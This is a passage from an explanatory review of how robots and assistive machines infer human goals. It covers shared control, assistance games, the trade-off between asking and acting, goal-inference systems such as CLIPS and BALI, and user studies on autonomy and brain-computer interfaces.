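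Whether the box is in the way depends on whose hand has to get past it. A robot's slim gripper might fit between the box and the soup where the cook's hand would not. If the robot judges the gap by its own gripper, it will use the 89% figure when the right one is 31%, and conclude that moving the box was part of the goal. To avoid this, the kitchen system needs good models of both the cook's arm and the kitchen.

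Accidents cause similar trouble for methods that match outcomes. In the earlier example of the woman with a tremor, a robot that matched how often cups broke learned to drop one in ten on purpose. Demo-JEPA would have the same problem with a video of someone knocking over a glass while clearing a table, because the spilled water is part of the scene that follows.

When someone fails or gives up, the outcome they wanted never appears, so an observer has no outcome to match. Eighteen-month-olds pass this kind of test when they watch an adult's hands slip off a dumbbell and then pull it apart themselves. XIRL would struggle because it builds its target from final frames, and the final frame of the failed attempt shows the dumbbell in one piece. But a machine that has learned how behaviour relates to known goals can succeed. In Schwarzer and colleagues' simulations, a robot moved an object to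 the intended place after the demonstrator had only reached towards the object.

AGENT includes a simpler version, modelled on Liu, Ullman and colleagues' experiment with ten-month-olds. A shape gives up when an obstacle is too hard to cross, and the observer must work out which of two objects it wants more. Without training on that type of trial, the inverse planner chose correctly 94% of the time, while the neural network scored 48%, no better than guessing.

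### Telling a wrong goal from a failed attempt

A robot that drops a cup may have correctly inferred where the cup was supposed to go. Success rates don't distinguish this failure from putting the cup in the wrong place, so researchers need a separate test of goal inference.

He and colleagues did this by giving the Franka arm its true subgoals. The robot used the codes from a recording of a Franka doing the task correctly, instead of predicting what its camera should show next. Any remaining failures must come from planning or movement.

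| Setting | Predicted subgoals | True subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, practised tasks | 31% | 34% |
| Simulation, tasks seen only on video | 45% | 55% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 36% | 42% |
| Real arms, practised tasks | 43% | 55% |
| Real arms, tasks seen only on video | 55% | 58% |
| Real arms, new tasks | 25% | 28% |

On new tasks in simulation, the robot failed 64% of the time with predicted subgoals and 58% of the time with true ones, so most of its failures had little to do with inference. The six-point difference is small enough to be chance, and on some tasks the robot did better with its own predictions. However, the comparison tests only whether the robot could predict the next scene, not whether it understood the purpose of the whole task.

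The researchers also tried using the codes from the demonstrator's video as subgoals without translating them for the Franka. This failed on every task. The robot was then trying to make its camera show a different arm, which no movement could achieve.

Changing how the robot chose its movements also made a large difference. With the real arms, a version that used a learned policy instead of a planner succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks seen only on video, compared with 55% for the original. On new tasks it did worse, at 15% compared with 25%. Both versions inferred subgoals with the same predictor, so these differences are weak evidence about how well either one interpreted the demonstration.

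Researchers can also test execution separately by giving robots movements to replay, so that they don't have to infer the goal. *CEI* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts the recorded movements of a robot with a two-fingered gripper into movements for other hands by lining up the surfaces that would touch the object. In simulations replaying these movements on 16 combinations of arm and hand, success at opening a drawer ranged from 78 to 100%. Stacking one cube on another worked about half the time with the best hand, but between 0 and 9% of the time with a three-fingered gripper. Small slips mattered much more in stacking, where the hand had to hold a cube steadily and let go of it in the right place.

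A robot can also fail because it no longer recognises what it sees. In *UniLatent* (2026), policies trained on a simulated Franka arm succeeded in 80 to 97% of attempts at three tasks on that arm, but in only 0 to 5% of attempts on two other arms, even though all three arms had the same type of gripper and accepted the same commands. The method trained the vision system to give images of different arms in the same position the same code. Average success on the other two arms rose to 76%, compared with 44.5% for the best method that edited the images instead. Much of the problem was that the new arms looked different on camera, so the low success rates alone did not show that the policies had failed to learn a goal that other bodies could use.

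## What does a wrong inference do to the help a machine gives?

Misreading a person's goal does no harm if the machine only watches, but a machine that acts on a wrong inference can bring the wrong thing, get in the way or finish a job that nobody wanted done. Even if it infers the right goal, a helper whose body differs from the person's has to work out which part of the task to take on.

### Serving a goal that only the person knows

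Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a mathematical description of a helper that doesn't know what the person wants. In their *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same world, each with their own set of actions. What happens next depends on both:

x′ ~ T(x, a_H, a_R)

Here a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The person and the robot receive the same reward, R(x, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches.

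In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watched a man make coffee every morning might adopt his reward function and try to get coffee for itself. An assistance game avoids this because the robot does well only when the man gets his coffee.

The game also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from the paper, a woman needs paperclips and staples. She can make two of either or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of either or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on what she makes herself and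 gains 4.1 on what the robot makes.

She has to do this because the robot's abilities differ from hers. If it could make 100 of one kind instead of 90, its options would be her own options scaled up, and making two staples would have led the robot to the best choice.

Many people won't adjust their behaviour to teach a robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that it is always more harmful for a robot to wrongly assume a person is teaching it than to wrongly assume they aren't. A designer who is unsure whether people will teach the robot therefore has some reason to build one that assumes they won't.

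### Sharing one set of controls

In *shared control*, a person and a machine steer the same device, such as a robotic arm. A common method blends their commands:

command = α × (machine's command) + (1 − α) × (person's command)

When α is 0, the person has full control. Many systems raise α as they become more confident about the person's goal. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. Their machine gave no help when the gap was below 30 percentage points, and α never rose above 0.7. If it estimated a 60% chance that the person wanted a cup and a 35% chance that they wanted a bowl, it would not help, because helping towards the wrong goal can be worse than not helping.

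The machine used the Boltzmann rule to infer goals from the arm's position and the person's joystick commands. It allowed for a 10% chance at every step that the person had changed goals, which kept an early mistake from becoming permanent. In tests with 12 able-bodied beginners, it outperformed existing methods.

The control device also limits what a person can do. A joystick with two axes can't control all of a robot arm's movements at once, so users switch between modes, such as one for moving across the table and another for moving up and down. A man who wants a jar on a high shelf may move the arm sideways first because the joystick is in that mode. A machine that wrongly assumes he could have moved it diagonally upwards may infer that he wants something on the table.

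### When to act, wait or ask

Suppose the delivery robot at the library ramp can go ahead and open a door for the man. Opening the right door saves him 20 seconds, and opening the wrong one costs him 40 because the robot is then in his way. If p is the probability that he wants the café, opening the café door saves him on average

20p − 40(1 − p) seconds

The robot could instead ask where he is going. The question takes 8 seconds of his time, so he saves 12. Or it could wait until he turns towards one of the doors, but its help would then save only 10.

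| Probability of the café | Open the café door now | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −10 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 12 | 10 |

The robot should act without asking only when it is more than about 87% sure. If a mistake lost him 400 seconds, it would have to be more than 98% sure. If he answered through a breath-operated switch and an answer took 30 seconds, asking would leave him 10 seconds worse off, so the robot should wait unless it was more than 83% sure.

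The calculation works only if p is right. The robot that wrongly assumed the man could climb stairs put the probability that he wanted the café at 95%, when it should have been 50%. It would open the café door, expecting to save him 17 seconds, but would delay him by 10 seconds on average. With the correct probability, it would have asked him and saved him 12 seconds. Programming a machine to ask when it is unsure would not prevent this error, because the mistake about his body makes the machine too confident to ask.

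### Dividing the work

A woman with weak shoulders is making soup with a robot. Getting the pan from a high shelf takes her 60 seconds and the robot 20. Adding a pinch of salt takes her 5 seconds and the robot 40. If the robot gets the pan and she adds the salt, the two jobs take 25 seconds in total. If they swap jobs, the total is 100 seconds. A robot that assumes she works at its own speed will expect a total of 60 seconds either way, so it may well leave her to get the pan, even though it has correctly inferred what she is making.

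*Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for 12 people to operate a robotic arm in a kitchen. In one, they did everything with a joystick. In the other, they steered the arm near an object and tapped a circle on a screen, and the machine took over some of the precise movements. The table shows how often they completed the hardest steps within five minutes.

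| Step | Joystick only | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 39% | Over 90% |
| Pour popcorn kernels into a jug | 78% | Over 90% |
| Grasp the jug's lid | 65% | 88% |
| Put the lid on | 57% | 67% |
| Open the microwave | Over 90% | 83% |

The machine helped most with the cabinet, where the arm has to swing in an arc while the wrist turns. Several people avoided the wrist mode and pulled in a straight line, and the door often bounced back. The microwave only required pushing a button, which people did well by themselves, but the machine sometimes failed at it because of bright sunlight, a badly planned path or an impatient user who interrupted it.

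### Combining actions with instructions

People often say something while they act, and each helps to explain the other. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that uses both. It assumes that the person has a *joint plan*, which covers what she will do and what she expects the assistant to do. She carries out her own part and sometimes mentions a few steps aloud. CLIPS then infers her goal and her plan together:

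P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(her actions | plan) × P(her words | plan)

If a woman puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, CLIPS can infer that she wants three of each. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words for the steps in each plan she might have.

CLIPS does not count its own past actions as evidence about her goal. If it did, it could conclude from having stood still so far that she must want something she can get without help.

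To choose how to help, CLIPS averages the effort still needed to reach each possible goal, weighting each goal by its probability, and picks the action with the lowest average. It can therefore choose an action that is useful for several goals. In one problem with two red doors, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and it picks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems. They also gave puzzles to 100 people. The table shows the puzzle results.

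| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Length of plan compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |

In the puzzles, inferring the goal from actions alone was barely better than guessing among four gems. CLIPS's goal inferences in these puzzles correlated closely with people's (0.93). In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

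The researchers designed many of the problems around ambiguous or incomplete instructions, which suits a method that combines evidence. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, saw only the final frame of each animation, so its score is weak evidence about current models. To measure plan length, the researchers simulated a person who followed a joint plan, which matches the assumption built into CLIPS.

The joint plan depends on what both bodies can do, since it assigns each step to someone who can do it. CLIPS was given this information, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it could treat the person's costs as unknown too. A real person may be wrong about the robot's body and make a plan that relies on something it can't do.

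### Goals that are not on a list

CLIPS chooses from a fixed list of goals and never asks questions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues removed both limits in BALI, a system they tested on cooking (*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2026). The person says something vague, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and then takes turns with the robot. After each of the person's actions, a language model proposes and scores dishes that fit what the person has said and done. The robot looks a few turns ahead, rates each possible step by how well it suits the likely dishes and the stated preferences, and takes the first step of the best sequence.

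BALI measures its uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when it is sure of one goal and largest when all n goals are equally likely. It asks a question when

−Σ P(goal) log P(goal) > C(t) × log n

The penalty for interrupting, C(t), is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. BALI picks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the dish could be oatmeal or a parfait.

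If C(t) is 0.5, a robot that correctly gives the library and the café equal chances asks, because its entropy is log 2, the maximum for two options. A robot that is wrongly 95% sure of one of them has only 29% of that entropy, so it stays silent. The rule also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. It treats doubt about two sauces the same way whether the person prefers one or is allergic to the other.

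Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated meals, using 30 recipes averaging about 23 steps each. The robot did not know the recipes in advance. GOOD, one of the rival methods, infers goals from conversation alone. The table shows how often each method's top guess was right and how many unneeded steps the robot took.

| Method | Top guess right | Unneeded steps per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model alone | 45% | 11.4 |
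| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 57% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 79% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI guessed the dish correctly about as often as GOOD did but took far fewer unneeded steps, so much of its advantage came from choosing steps that suited several likely dishes. Asking about two questions per meal made its guesses much more accurate but only slightly reduced unneeded steps. The paper also reports that the last wrong guess came in the first 6 to 7% of the meal, which is hard to reconcile with a top guess that was wrong at least a fifth of the time.

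Knowing more in advance helped even more. When BALI had the full list of recipes and many examples of how to make each one, it averaged 0.12 unneeded steps without questions and zero with questions.

The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. A demonstration with a real robot covered only three meals, cooked by members of the research group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step. Ghose and colleagues also assumed that both partners could do every step and would take equally long, so these results don't show how BALI would divide the work with someone who can't reach a shelf.

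### More help or more control?

In Styler and colleagues' kitchen study, shared control roughly halved the median reported workload, from 50 to 25 out of 100 for making popcorn and from 40 to 23 for getting a drink. Yet only six of the 12 participants preferred it, while five preferred the joystick and one liked both. Those who chose the joystick valued control and flexibility, and some enjoyed trying to beat the machine's time. Everyone used shared control first, so practice may have made the joystick seem easier.

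People may dislike losing control even when the machine has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked 24 people from the general public to guide a robot arm to an object. The machine was given the target object in advance, so it could not infer the wrong goal. As the machine's share of control rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in charge of it. Collier and colleagues also describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were, on average, more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, although automation took much less effort.

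The result can differ when every command is hard to give. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had 30 healthy adults direct simulated kitchen robots with their gaze and brain signals recorded through the scalp. Participants generally preferred full automation. Step-by-step control gave them the weakest sense of agency, perhaps because the system often misread their brain signals.

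Preferences may also depend on what someone can do without the machine. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people who had limited movement. One of them had a robotic arm and estimated that using it to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take 45 minutes, compared with about a minute and a half for the feeding robot. Participants showed no clear preference for more automation, but those with the most limited movement rated the robot as more useful. On average, they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time.

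These studies mostly varied how much the machine did, not how well it inferred what people wanted. Users tapped an object or named a food to indicate their goal, or the researchers told the machine what it was. The studies therefore can't show whether people would give up control for more accurate inference. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study suggesting that how much help people want depends partly on how accurately the machine predicts their intent.

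Some evidence suggests that inferring intent helps people whose signals are hard to read. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an AI system that infers what a person is trying to do from brain signals. According to the study's abstract, quoted by Special Education Today, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the usual rate and could move blocks with a robotic arm only with the AI's help. But these results come from one participant, and there are few possible goals when moving a block on a table.

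*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes machines that take more control when a user is slow or gives erratic commands. This makes sense if the user finds the device hard to operate. But if a robot arm is heading for the wrong cup, the user will push the joystick hard in the other direction. A machine that mistakes this for difficulty will take more control when it should give control back.

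### Asking the person

Asking a question can reveal a goal that the person's movement leaves unclear, and the machine doesn't need a model of the person's body to understand the answer. It can also ask about the body itself. If the delivery robot asks the man once whether he can use stairs, his answer will correct the false confidence that kept it from asking where he was going, though the robot still won't know his destination today. It may need to check again, since what people can do changes with illness, tiredness and new equipment.

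Questions can become a burden, though. One participant in a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues disliked approving each step and wanted to give a single command. As a group, the participants preferred to control the robot by voice when eating alone and by screen when eating with someone else. One participant said the voice system interrupted the conversation.

Answers can be ambiguous too. If a machine's question offers only its existing candidate goals, it may leave out the one the person wants and force them to choose among wrong options. In one of BALI's real meals, the robot asked whether the cook would use the pan or the bowl. The cook wanted the bowl, but someone planning to use the oven would have had no good answer.

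Some people who would benefit most from a helper can't easily speak. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with paralysis and severely impaired speech who used a brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. The implant turned his attempts to speak into text at an average of 56 words a minute, and he rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct. He could answer a robot's questions with little trouble, but few people have such an implant.

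Brain signals can also direct a robot without words. *NI-ACT* (2026) points out that a system that decodes each movement keeps the person in charge throughout, but its errors build up. A system that decodes only the goal leaves the movement to the robot, but usually reduces the signal to a label, such as the name of an object, and loses finer detail.

Another approach is to let the robot start and watch for signs that the person objects. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system that detects the brain's response to an unwanted movement with about 70% accuracy. Suppose that one movement in ten is unwanted and that the system is equally accurate for both kinds. Out of 100 movements, it would flag seven of the ten unwanted ones and 27 of the 90 others. If the robot stopped at every alarm, about four in five stops would interrupt movements the person was happy with. The researchers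 instead used the signals as evidence for inverse reinforcement learning, and after three to five demonstrations people had to intervene significantly less often.
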